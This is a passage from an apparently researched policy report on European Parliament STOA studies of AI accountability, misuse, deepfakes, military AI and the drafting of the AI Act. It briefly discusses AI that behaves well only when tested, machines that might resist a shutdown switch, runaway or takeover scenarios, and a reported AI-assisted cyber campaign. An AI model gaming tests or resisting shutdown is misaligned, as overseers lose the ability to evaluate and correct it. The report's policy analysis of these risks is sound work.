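3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it would reduce each problem.
4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access once the system is running.
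5. The public comments on the draft.
6. The authority deals with the comments and publishes the final version.
7. It repeats the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The obvious weakness is that the authority assesses itself. Koene and colleagues worry that officials will treat the assessment as a formality and then forget about it. If the authority leaves out a system or ignores a serious concern, they want the public to be able to complain to an oversight body or go to court, and to stop the authority from using the system. They also suggest that the law could fund an independent, government-wide body, similar to an inspector general's office, to support outside researchers, who would otherwise be unpaid for finding faults.

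The study leaves the exact arrangements to each country and does not name a European body that would be in charge. The GDPR already requires companies and public authorities to assess high-risk data processing, but companies do not have to publish those assessments, and outside researchers have no part in them. The algorithmic impact assessment is more open but covers fewer organisations. It applies to private suppliers only through their contracts, in which an authority can require them to disclose test results instead of treating them as trade secrets.

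The study describes other people's proposals for a regulator that would cover companies in general. One, by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, would bar anyone from selling the riskiest algorithms without prior approval from an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

### One assessment that works and one that fails

Suppose a city wants a program to score benefit claims for possible fraud. In this example, whose figures are all invented, 400 of the city's 20,000 claimants are cheating. The program would pick 1,000 claims a year for investigation, and in trials 200 of those were fraudulent. The city then considers buying a general language model for its staff, without deciding what they will do with it.

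| Entry | Benefit-fraud score | Model with no fixed purpose | Does the second entry work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Software that selects people for investigation | Covered only if the definition goes beyond automated decisions | Partly |
| Purpose and scope | Choose 1,000 claims a year for a caseworker to check | Whatever staff find useful | No |
| Inaccuracy | 800 honest people investigated; 200 frauds missed | Error rates for the tasks someone thought of testing | Partly |
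| Bias and people affected | Claimants, especially those with irregular earnings | Potentially anyone | No |
| Reducing the harm | No payment stops before a caseworker has heard the claimant | General rules, such as keeping medical files out of it | Partly |
| Access for researchers | Past scores and the results of investigations | Permission to test the model | Yes |
| Public comment | Claimants' groups know what they are being asked to accept | Nobody knows which uses to comment on | No |
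| Renewal | Every two years, or when the scoring changes | At every new version and every new use | Not on a two-year schedule |

The city council could use the figures in the first column to debate the program. Four out of five investigations would involve an honest person, and the program would still miss half the fraud. But it would find ten times as many frauds as picking claims at random, which would find only 20 in 1,000 investigations. A reasonable council could decide either way. In a real case, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government in February 2020 from using SyRI, a system that looked for likely benefit fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked.

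In the second column, most of the problems come from the lack of a stated purpose. Koene and colleagues, following Friedler and others, stress that a system needs a stated purpose so that people can measure its performance against it. Without one, the city cannot say what counts as an error or whom the errors would hurt. Koene and colleagues also quote Tutt's warning that people may copy an algorithm and reuse it in ways its maker "never could have imagined". Tutt was explaining how hard it can be to assign blame afterwards, and they do not consider how such reuse affects an assessment made in advance.

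The city could fix much of this by assessing each use separately. It could have one form for translating letters and another for summarising planning applications, each with its own purpose, group of affected people and error rate. That would take more work, but it would cover the uses that officials can foresee.

The assessment would not cover an ability that no official plans to use. If the model can also write software for breaking into computers, that fact belongs on neither form, and the city could not test for it properly. The developer is better placed to test for it before release, and the EU's AI Act later imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Like van Wynsberghe's written records, the assessment also begins too late for dangers that appear while a developer is still testing a system, as they did with the AI agents of 2026.

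### General AI and loss of control in these papers

Koene and colleagues do not mention AGI, superintelligence or AI escaping human control in their sections on fairness, technical methods and existing proposals for regulation. None of the four options in their summary concerns these subjects either. They mention "value alignment" once, as an example of vague language in corporate codes of ethics that gives engineers little practical help.

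They come closest to discussing large-scale harm when they summarise Tutt's case for a new agency. He argued that algorithms may make "grievous errors with low probability" and that the failure of one running a power grid could threaten many lives. He thought lawsuits and bad publicity would correct such errors too slowly, so an expert should check the algorithm before it is used. The argument from small chances is the same as Boucher's, but Tutt applies it to existing software and proposes an agency that could act on it.

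One of the proposals that Koene and colleagues drew on, Tutt's 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*, includes a five-level scale for classifying algorithms. The fourth level is for a machine that can pass as human in conversation, and the fifth is for one that can repeatedly improve itself. Koene and colleagues also suggest classifying algorithms by complexity, but they discuss only how predictable and explainable a system is and how much harm it could do.

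Koene and colleagues also summarise Matthew Scherer's plan, from *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), under which an agency would certify AI systems and makers of uncertified ones would face much stricter liability. Scherer distinguished between a system that its legally responsible operators can no longer control and one that no human can control. His plan was partly a response to the danger of losing control. In Koene and colleagues' summary, the agency certifies safety, which they define broadly enough to include discrimination, but they leave out the loss of control. They were writing about fairness and had little reason to include it, but a member of Parliament would not have learned from them that people had proposed these institutions with more powerful AI in mind.

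Early in the GDPR study, Sartor describes much the same danger as Boucher's runaway AI, and says it could leave people in the position animals are now in relative to us. He reports that some prominent scientists and business people regard this as an existential risk, while others hope such a machine would cure disease and end poverty. He takes the risk seriously but considers it too early for policy, because he thinks general AI is decades away and people need more experience with advanced AI before they can judge how to respond. The rest of the study is about specialised AI.

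STOA published Sartor's advice to wait in the same month as Boucher's long explainer, in which he suggested four measures connected with speculative AI. Members who read both received conflicting advice. Sartor's reason for waiting is a good argument against expensive or restrictive laws, since lawmakers who know little about a technology will probably regulate it badly. It does not rule out cheap measures that would help people learn more. It also depends on the experience arriving in time and on early mistakes being correctable.

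The published summary of Castelluccia and Le Métayer's study does not mention general AI, although the full study might do so in passing. The harm to "society as a whole" that the European Parliament lists there is political manipulation, which could be grave but does not require a machine to escape control.

### Health care, workplaces and datasets

STOA's later studies apply similar remedies to particular sectors. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), by Karim Lekadir and colleagues, covers seven kinds of risk, including errors that injure patients, biased tools and gaps in accountability. Its suggestions include an "AI passport" that would record how developers built and tested each medical tool.

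*AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation* (2022) examines software that helps employers recruit, appraise and discipline staff, and how well existing EU law and the proposed AI Act protect workers. *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems* (2022) looks in the data for the source of bias. The study argues that rejecting AI because it is biased would only hide the discrimination already present in society, since people can at least inspect and correct a machine.

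Each of these studies is mainly about checking a system with a known use for known kinds of harm. The committees dealing with hospitals and employment presumably needed this.

### Whether accountability today prepares for advanced AI

Researchers have argued for years about whether work on AI's present harms supports or competes with work on the dangers of more powerful systems. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, thought it was a mistake to divide the two, because the rules and habits that people establish for today's systems will shape how they deal with later ones. Some technical problems, such as making a system's decisions understandable, also occur in both current and more powerful systems.

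The STOA studies offer some support for this. An authority with the right to inspect source code, and staff who know how to do it, is better prepared for a dangerous system than one with neither. Koene and colleagues also mention a proposal that the EU fund red teams and protect them legally. Red teams are at least as useful for testing a powerful AI agent as for testing a credit score. A regulator that had never made a bank correct its software would have little chance of making a large AI company delay a release.

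Other tools transfer badly. Testing a system's behaviour works well for a fraud score, which cannot recognise a test. It is much less reliable for an AI that behaves well only during tests, like the cars in Boucher's emissions example. Koene and colleagues consider the alternative, looking inside the system, technically difficult.

Liability is limited instead by what a company can pay. Under strict liability, which the study also discusses, a company must pay for the harm its system causes even if nobody can prove fault. This gives the company a good reason to be careful as long as it can afford the damages. But a firm worth €10 billion that causes €1 trillion of harm can pay only 1% of it, so the threat of damages reflects only a small part of the danger. A large enough disaster might also leave no court to order payment.

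In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because people use them to express four separate distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. These distinctions matter for the subjects covered in the STOA papers.

| Subject | AI required | Timing | Certainty | Possible scale |
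|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-fraud score | Existing | Now | Well documented | Serious for each person wronged |
| Faulty algorithm in a power grid | Existing | Now or soon | Uncertain | Very large |
| Runaway AI | Not yet built | Unknown | Very uncertain | Human extinction |

The danger to the power grid requires no breakthrough in AI, but an assessment designed to find bias could easily miss it. A parliament that sorted its work into near-term and long-term risks might therefore neglect this danger, even though it is both current and extreme.

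Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more practical answer in *Bridging the gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement". People who disagree about fundamental reasons can still agree on a particular measure, as judges often do. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about runaway AI could both vote for compulsory audits. But when they have to write the details, the first will want auditors to compare error rates between groups, while the second will want them to look for deception and dangerous abilities. A law that requires audits without specifying what they should cover may satisfy neither.

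The argument became angrier in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models replied that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power. They also asked lawmakers to make companies disclose their training data and prove that their products are safe. Many of the people they criticised could have supported both demands, which is some evidence for Stix and Maas's view.

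Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligence from an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation and growing inequality, that might weaken society until it could no longer recover from a shock. If she is right about accumulation, the harms in STOA's accountability studies are also part of a long-term risk. But almost any social problem could be part of the accumulation, so her account makes it hard to say which harms matter. It also gives no reason to neglect the risk of a sudden takeover.

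In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or disinformation, and immediate harms remained their greater worry. This is some evidence against the claim that discussing extinction makes the public forget present harms. It is less informative about an institution with a fixed budget, such as STOA, where money spent on one study could not be spent on another.

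## Disinformation, deepfakes and weapons: how far the studies took misuse

The accountability studies mostly concern officials and companies that do harm without meaning to. STOA also commissioned work on deliberate harm by people such as propagandists, blackmailers and hostile armies. Three of the five 2019 studies on STOA's list of AI publications are about disinformation or political campaigning. Two more studies, in 2021, dealt with deepfakes and with the weapons of 2040.

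The studies' work on misuse is mostly about harm to individuals or to democracy. The most serious outcome in the deepfake study is an armed conflict that starts because a government believes a forgery. The studies rarely mention AI-assisted biological weapons, now a standard example of catastrophic misuse.

### Dual use and autonomous weapons

Boucher's 2019 briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters*, devotes about a page to military AI. He starts from dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve civilian and military purposes. The technique that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft, for example, can also help it find a target. He writes that civilian AI used to follow military research, but armies now more often adapt what civilians have developed. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was therefore funding civilian AI projects that it expected to benefit the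 armed forces. A law that covered only military laboratories would not cover much of this work.

Boucher distinguishes weapons by how much a person controls them. With a "human in the loop", a person makes every decision to fire. With a "human on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. A "fire and forget" weapon, such as the Harpy drone, completes its mission without supervision. Having a human on the loop is safe only if that person notices a mistake in time. Boucher's warning about pilots who rely too heavily on automated controls presumably applies to people supervising weapons too.

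He judged that fully autonomous weapons that kill people were "certainly within the capabilities of today's AI". Oddly, he put this in the half of the briefing on speculative challenges, next to artificial consciousness. He seems to have done so because he considered any broad agreement on which weapons to forbid speculative. A member who read only the headings could have thought the weapons themselves were a distant possibility.

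Boucher does not say how many people such weapons could kill. That depends largely on how many weapons an attacker can afford, because a few people can launch a great many at once if the weapons need no operators. The only remedy he mentions is a moratorium, which he thinks would be hard to enforce.

He gives cyberattacks one sentence, saying that AI can help both attackers and defenders with hacking and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). He says a little more about information warfare, in which bots can influence public debate and campaigners can use voter profiles to choose a message for each person. He thinks this is particularly hard for liberal democracies to counter, since their critics can call any response an attack on free speech.

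### Disinformation and political campaigns

STOA published its three studies on these subjects in March 2019, two months before European elections in which about 400 million people could vote. Disinformation comes mainly from governments, political campaigns and people who earn money from false stories. AI can help them choose targets and spread messages, but the studies give at least as much attention to its use as a defence.

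*Automated tackling of disinformation* (Alaphilippe, Gizikis and colleagues, 2019) examines the threats from false information online and the available ways to detect and counter it. Its annexes list more than 60 European initiatives against disinformation. *Regulating disinformation with AI* (Marsden and Meyer, 2019) examines how platforms' use of software to find and remove false content affects freedom of expression and media pluralism. Its options range from self-regulation by the platforms to legislation.

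Such a filter can go wrong in the same way as the station cameras that flagged mostly innocent people. A parliament might order platforms to use a filter that correctly judges 95% of both true and false posts. If 10,000 of a million posts were false, the platforms would then delete 9,500 false posts and 49,500 true ones.

Lisa-Maria Neudert and Nahema Marchal, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote the third study, *Polarisation and the use of technology in political campaigns and communication*. They looked at how algorithms and data analysis can both support and undermine democratic decisions, and they too ended with policy options.

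The number of people exposed to a disinformation campaign is a poor guide to whether it counts as catastrophic misuse. Disinformation can reach more people than any bomb, but a false post does most of them little harm. The serious damage is indirect, such as when enough voters believe a lie to change an election result. Even then, it is hard to say how much of the damage AI caused, because the liars also needed a platform and a public willing to believe them.

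### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording made with AI in which someone appears to say or do something they never said or did. For *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed nine experts. The researchers describe attackers ranging from anonymous individuals and fraudsters to foreign intelligence agencies.

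AI lets people without special skills make convincing forgeries. One common method, the generative adversarial network, uses one program to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Better detection can therefore lead to better forgeries, because a forger can use a detector to find flaws to fix. Van Huijstee and colleagues also report that small changes in how people make deepfakes can drastically reduce a detector's reliability.

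Most of the harm that had already happened was sexual abuse. The company Sensity AI estimated that 90 to 95% of deepfakes were pornography made without the subject's consent, and that about 90% of those targeted women. One chatbot that produced fake nude pictures had been used against more than 100,000 women. Deepfakes had also been used for fraud, as when a caller with a cloned voice persuaded a British energy firm to transfer €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian bank account.

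The evidence of political harm is less clear. In 2018 a video appeared of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, whom nobody had seen in public for months. Rumours spread that it was a deepfake, and soldiers attempted a coup. The suspicion was enough to cause the crisis, whether or not the video was fake. A man posing as an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny also deceived MEPs on a video call, but he probably used no deepfake technology.

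Van Huijstee and colleagues cite an experiment in which deepfakes convinced people of events that had never happened, but no more often than false text or audio did. In another experiment they cite, people warned about fake videos came to distrust all videos, without getting better at spotting the fakes. The second result casts doubt on public education as a solution, although other research suggests that showing people labelled examples makes them less susceptible to ordinary misinformation.

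AI had therefore added more to sexual abuse and fraud than to political deception by 2021. That could change as forgery gets cheaper, because an attacker who can produce thousands of videos may succeed even if each one persuades few people. Van Huijstee and colleagues also repeat Brown and colleagues' warning that readers may be unable to tell GPT-3's text from human writing. GPT-3 was the most general AI system of the time, but in this passage they treat it mainly as a tool for producing misinformation.

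The STOA researchers think deepfakes could, at the largest scale, cause violent unrest, attacks on politicians or even war between states. They also quote a conclusion that deepfakes do not seriously threaten the stability of the global financial system, though emerging markets are more exposed.

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published three months before the study, required people who make deepfakes to label them. Van Huijstee and colleagues point out that malicious users will not do so and that the proposal did not specify a penalty for them. The proposal also treated police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk, but not the software for making them. Van Huijstee and colleagues offer options in five groups. The assessments in the table's last column are not theirs.

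| Group | Examples of options | Effect on an attacker who ignores the law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Legal duties for software providers; treating deepfake software as high-risk | Some, unless he can get the software elsewhere |
| Creation | Clearer labelling rules; criminal law; agreements between states | Little if nobody can identify him |
| Circulation | Detection software on platforms; slower sharing | Some, because it does not require his cooperation |
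| Target | Support for victims; stronger data protection authorities | Little, but victims may recover sooner |
| Audience | Labels for trustworthy sources; media education | Little, but fewer people may believe him |

The European Parliamentary Research Service's four-page options brief, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), concentrates on the proposed AI Act, the proposed Digital Services Act and the GDPR. These laws are suited to regulating companies with offices in Europe, but they are much less useful against a foreign intelligence service, the most likely source of a forgery intended to start a war.

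### The battlefield of 2040

The 2021 defence study had the longest time horizon. STOA commissioned it from RAND Europe, a research institute, at the request of Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. *Innovative technologies shaping the 2040 battlefield* (Pataki, 2021) summarises the results. The researchers examined six groups of technologies, including AI, autonomous systems and biotechnology.

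The attackers here are mainly hostile states. AI and related technologies would help them collect and analyse data faster than their opponents, and might blur the line between war and hostile acts short of war. But the researchers doubt that technology alone will transform warfare. They expect more to depend on how armed forces adapt, and think war will remain nearly as unpredictable as it is now.

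The options would help European forces adopt new technology. The EU and its members could develop a broad range of military capabilities, help their institutions adapt faster, and work more closely with industry on research. One reason to work with industry is that private companies develop many of these technologies and sell them worldwide, outside governments' direct control. This also matters for misuse, since terrorists may be able to buy the same technologies as armies. Pataki's summary, however, presents it as an obstacle to European armies and does not estimate how many people the new weapons might kill.

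### Biological weapons, infrastructure and mass casualties

Searching these texts for the most destructive kinds of misuse gives the following results.

| Text | AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Deliberate mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boucher's briefing of 2019 | Absent | Absent | Not discussed, though he covers autonomous weapons |
| Van Huijstee and colleagues' summary and chapter on risks | Absent | Absent | Implied by armed conflict; no number |
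| Pataki's summary of the battlefield study | Biotechnology named, but no such weapon | Absent | Implied by war; no number |

The last row is weak evidence about the study itself, because a full treatment of military biotechnology would probably deal with weapons somewhere. The disinformation studies had little reason to mention weapons. In STOA's other work on AI, Tutt's failing power grid comes closest to an attack on infrastructure, though it is an accident, and the ethics survey's warning about cheap drones comes closest to mass killing.

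STOA's work on other technologies may cover some of these risks. One of its 2021 foresight studies was about genome editing, which is related to biological weapons. It also published a study of cybersecurity in EU defence policy in 2017, and its December 2018 annual lecture had AI and cybersecurity in its title. Both are related to attacks on infrastructure. But separate projects can easily miss a danger that combines two technologies, and the titles do not show whether anyone considered how AI might help an attacker.

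### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2018, before any of these studies came out, 26 researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed report on misuse. Its lead author was Miles Brundage, who also wrote one of STOA's four essays of 2018. The researchers considered AI that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years, and divided the threats into digital, physical and political.

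They thought AI would reduce the work needed for existing attacks, make new ones possible and change what a typical attack looks like. Phishing illustrates the first effect. Suppose a criminal can send 2,000 standard messages a day, of which one in 1,000 works, or write 20 personal ones, of which one in ten works. Either way, he gets two victims a day. With software that writes 2,000 equally convincing personal messages a day, he would get 200.

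The physical threats included swarms of drones and ordinary products that terrorists could turn into weapons. In one imagined case, a cleaning robot enters a ministry, works normally until it recognises the finance minister, and then explodes. The researchers asked governments to work closely with technical experts, and asked AI researchers to consider misuse before publishing.

STOA's studies covered the political threats well. The defence study dealt more with physical threats from armies than from terrorists, and Boucher gives cyberattacks one sentence, while the 2018 report discusses them at length. The studies left out biological weapons, but so did the 2018 report's main scenarios, so the omission was common among specialists at the time. It was harder to defend by March 2022, when researchers at a small American drug company reported that software for designing medicines could also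 propose thousands of highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, though they made none of them.

### The evidence in 2026

By 2026 there was direct evidence of serious cyber misuse, while the evidence on biological weapons remained uncertain. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. For biology, the best test is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. About 5% of those who could use language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical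 single task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and it did not test how much AI helps trained biologists. *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence* (König, 2026), from STOA's German counterpart, covers the combination of these two technologies, which is missing from the texts in the table. It reviews the latest evidence on how AI might affect the spread of biological weapons and recommends policies for managing the uncertainty.

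## The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the texts Parliament adopted

STOA's studies could affect the law only through the members who read them. The Panel set up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) as the EU was preparing to legislate on AI. Over the next four years, Parliament adopted two long resolutions on AI and then the AI Act. In the first resolution, members cited five STOA papers but did not mention general AI. In the second, they mentioned it mainly to set it aside. Loss of control instead entered EU law through the negotiations over general-purpose models, and there is little evidence that STOA's explainers contributed much to this.

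### A centre inside STOA

The Panel decided to create the Centre on 19 December 2019 and presented it at a workshop in Brussels on 29 January 2020. Boucher (2020) explains in *STOA establishes a centre of dialogue and expertise on AI* that STOA wanted to extend and diversify its work in a crucial field. The timing was good because the Commission published its White Paper on AI, the forerunner of the AI Act, three weeks after the workshop.

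The Centre's mandate is to produce studies, hold public events and give people inside and outside Parliament a place to exchange information on AI. It offers expertise on "the possibilities and limitations of AI" and on its ethical, legal, economic and societal implications. That description is broad enough to cover general AI, along with almost any other AI topic.

At the workshop, STOA's chair, Eva Kaili, announced that the Centre would set global standards. By November, Boucher was describing a more modest aim of improving discussion and policy-making while the EU tried to influence global standards. This aim is more realistic, because a parliamentary research service cannot set standards.

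The Centre works within STOA and acts on the Panel's decisions, so the members who chose STOA's topics also chose the Centre's. The Centre's list of AI papers goes back to 2016, which makes it hard to tell which publications are its own.

STOA added outside advice by recruiting an International Advisory Board to help it plan its work on science and technology, especially AI. By November 2020, 21 people from universities, international organisations, companies and think tanks had agreed to join. Boucher's announcement does not list their names, so readers cannot tell from it whether any specialised in AI safety. STOA also partnered with the OECD's Global Parliamentary Network, through which legislators from different countries compare experiences, and the two organisations made a series of podcasts on AI in 2021.

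### The events of 2020 and 2021

STOA's February 2022 list contains ten events from the Centre's launch to the end of 2021. Two were about AI and the rule of law. Others dealt with land management from space, online platforms, climate risks in finance, and 6G networks. None of the ten titles mentions general AI, superintelligence or AI safety. The last event on the list whose title is about fearing the future is the October 2017 workshop that led to the four essays.

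Titles are weak evidence of what an event covered, as the count of publications showed, and only some of the events have written summaries. *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020) reports on the launch workshop. The main speaker, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, argued for caution with high-risk uses of AI, especially in health care and transport. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, compared AI to a "beast we need to tame". In Kritikos's account, Renda meant that AI should serve a purpose instead of being an end in itself, not that it might escape human control. The risks Kritikos lists are to privacy, equal treatment, democracy, dignity and the right to assemble.

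In March 2021 STOA held a workshop on the ethics of disruptive technologies with three research projects that had received €10 million from the EU. García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* that the workshop aimed to identify the main ethical challenges and best practice, with the coming AI law in mind.

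The session that came closest to the long-term question was a round table on 29 September 2021 titled "How will Artificial Intelligence change humanity?". EPRS organised it, not the Centre, though Kaili gave the keynote speech. Papunen (2021) records what the speakers said in *All-encompassing transformation, creative AI and superhumans*.

Vladimir Sucha of UNESCO, who with Jean-Philippe Gammel of the Commission had written the report under discussion, expected brain-computer interfaces and "digital immortality" to produce superhumans, meaning people with extra powers rather than machines cleverer than people. He also warned that AI might come to manipulate most human decisions, because machines were already better than people at recognising emotions, which drive most decisions. He cited a newspaper column written by GPT-3 as evidence that creativity was no longer unique to humans.

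Laura Nurski of the think tank Bruegel thought it vital to give algorithms good targets for as long as humans decide what they optimise. She also worried that people who stop making decisions may lose the ability to make them, the slow loss of control that Boucher had illustrated with an air crash. Renda, more bluntly, wanted people to discuss these matters together before the utopia turned into "a dystopia where AI will kill us".

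On the three questions set out at the beginning, the session mentioned an extreme risk, but Papunen does not report that anyone explained how AI might come to kill us or what Parliament should do about it. Her summary does not mention superintelligence either. Boucher's study had offered both a mechanism and a policy option a year earlier.

### The 2020 report on the ethics of AI

Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to propose them. In October 2020 it asked for a law on the ethics of AI and attached a complete draft. The Spanish socialist Ibán García del Blanco steered the text through the legal affairs committee, and the full Parliament approved it by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions.

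The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), has 150 numbered paragraphs, none of which mentions general AI or superintelligence. The recurring risks are bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and unfair treatment of workers. A few passages touch on control or on very large-scale harm.

| Passage | What members wanted | Connection with long-term risk |
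|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 11 | Measures that let people regain control of high-risk AI | Loss of control, in general terms |
| Paragraph 34 | Research to protect AI from manipulation with "incalculable consequences" | Large harm, mainly through disinformation |
| Paragraph 97 | Priority for quantum computing and defences against attacks that use it | Critical infrastructure, but the danger comes from quantum computers |
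| Paragraph 101 | People able to switch off military AI that exceeds its mission | Loss of control, in defence only |
| Paragraph 144 | A code of conduct for AI weapons, similar to the rules on chemical and biological ones | The comparison only; nothing on AI helping to make such weapons |
| Draft law, recital 10 | A "fail-safe shutdown" that the deployer or user can always trigger | Loss of control, for any AI |

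Paragraph 11 covers the development and use of high-risk AI "including but not exclusively by human beings". Read literally, this would include AI that develops other AI, which is part of what Boucher called runaway AI. But the committee did not explain the phrase and may have meant only automated decisions.

The most useful passage is Recital 10, which says that technical complexity should never prevent someone from halting a system that threatens to break the rules. A legislator can demand this of a credit-scoring program because the program has no way of resisting. If a machine learns to protect itself, the demand can be met only if someone has solved the "big red button" problem described in the ethics survey. Members had cited that survey, but they did not call for research into a switch that a capable machine would not interfere with in any of the 150 paragraphs.

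Parliament had been more open about the subject in February 2017, when it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots in which it recognised that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. An early draft by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, also mentioned the possible consequences for humanity's survival. The 2020 report cites the 2017 resolution, but its own paragraphs do not repeat the point about AI surpassing human intellectual capacity.

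### What the citation proves

The report opens with 26 entries that begin "having regard to". One lists five STOA papers: *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, the ethics survey of March 2020, the governance study by Koene and colleagues, Kritikos's legal briefing, and a "What if" note about ethical algorithms. Other entries cite the European Green Deal, a resolution on the equality of languages and a convention on national minorities.

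Such a list shows that someone working on the text knew of the five papers and thought them relevant. Members could have voted for the text without reading the papers, so the list does not show that the papers changed their minds.

An idea that appears in a STOA paper and in the report, but not in the other sources the members used, would suggest that the paper influenced the report. The fail-safe shutdown is not such an idea, because the ethics survey and the guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which the report also cites, both discuss an off switch. Human oversight, transparency and explainability were just as common in the guidelines of the time.

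The 2018 collection's influence is also hard to trace because its four authors disagreed. Members who ignored superintelligence may have agreed with Bentley that it was fiction, or may never have opened the collection. If they had called for precautions against it, they could have been prompted by Häggström's essay or by a newspaper article.

The omission of Boucher's June 2020 study, the only STOA paper with policy measures on runaway AI, is perhaps more informative. It may not have been a judgement on the study, though. The newest of the five papers dates from March 2020, so whoever compiled the list may have finished it before the study came out.

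### The special committee on AI in a digital age

Parliament voted in June 2020 to set up a special committee, AIDA, to examine AI's effects on the economy and plan the EU's approach. Its members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as chair at their first meeting in September, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. He later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.

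STOA's officials wanted the committee to use their work. When Boucher announced his study in June 2020, he called it timely and mentioned the new committee in the same paragraph. Slides about the committee from the European Parliament (2020) link to a list of Parliament's recent studies on AI. A faulty link in STOA's own January 2021 list points to a folder on Parliament's server named "STOA-AIDA-tmp", which suggests that officials were preparing material for the committee. The members could therefore find the studies easily.

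Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the committee's report. The European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) appeared in November 2021. The committee approved the final version by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Members wanted the public debate to focus on AI's "enormous potential to complement human labour" (IEU Monitoring, 2022), and they warned that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological leadership.

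The adopted text addresses general AI in a single paragraph. Members wrote that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical ideas such as general AI, superintelligence and the singularity. They doubted whether anyone could build such "speculative" AI and asked legislators to concentrate on the risks of AI that already makes or informs decisions. They proposed no measure for general AI and left out the dialogue with other countries that Boucher had suggested.

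This paragraph and those around it are better evidence of STOA's influence than the 2020 citation. Like Boucher, Members divided AI into waves and dated symbolic AI from the 1950s to the 1990s. "Speculative" was also his usual word for AI that does not exist. DARPA had used a similar wave scheme in 2017, but the three similarities together make it quite likely that whoever drafted these paragraphs had one of his explainers to hand.

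If so, members kept his doubt that general AI was near but left out his argument based on very small probabilities. A drafter with limited space would naturally choose the undisputed history and definitions over a conditional argument about improbable events.

### General-purpose AI and the AI Act

The documents of these years use several similar terms. When Anthony Gooch of the OECD called AI a general-purpose technology at the launch workshop, he meant that it affects every part of life, as electricity does, even if each program does only one thing. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is a single model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. AGI is a higher standard, and a model can meet the Act's definition without coming near it.

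The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by intended purpose and had no rules specific to general-purpose models. Software for choosing job applicants was high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements before sale, while most other software could enter the market freely. A company could therefore sell a model with no stated purpose and have few duties, and the smaller firm that turned it into a recruitment tool would be responsible for a model it had not trained and could not inspect.

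STOA's advisers discussed the proposal with members of the Panel two months later. Boucher and Pierer (2021), in *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*, record an unattributed suggestion that concentrating on specific applications might be "a missed opportunity to address general purpose AI", which could become increasingly important. Participants also warned that fixed lists of techniques and uses would soon be out of date, and that many low-risk applications could combine to cause serious harm. They questioned whether companies should assess their own compliance.

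One of the most prescient remarks in STOA's records from this period concerned the growing importance of general-purpose AI systems. It came 17 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a meeting that does not appear in the Centre's list of events. In the record, nobody connected the remark with loss of control.

In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, discussed a draft that would have exempted general-purpose systems unless someone put them to a regulated use. By December 2022 it had reversed that approach, and the rules for these systems changed again in each later text.

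| Text | Term used | Duties of the company that makes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | None specific to such models |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | The high-risk requirements, in a form to be settled later, if the system might have a high-risk use; none if the maker genuinely rules out all such uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy; test with independent experts; document and register the model |
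| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Technical documents, respect for copyright and a summary of training content; further duties if the model poses "systemic risk" |

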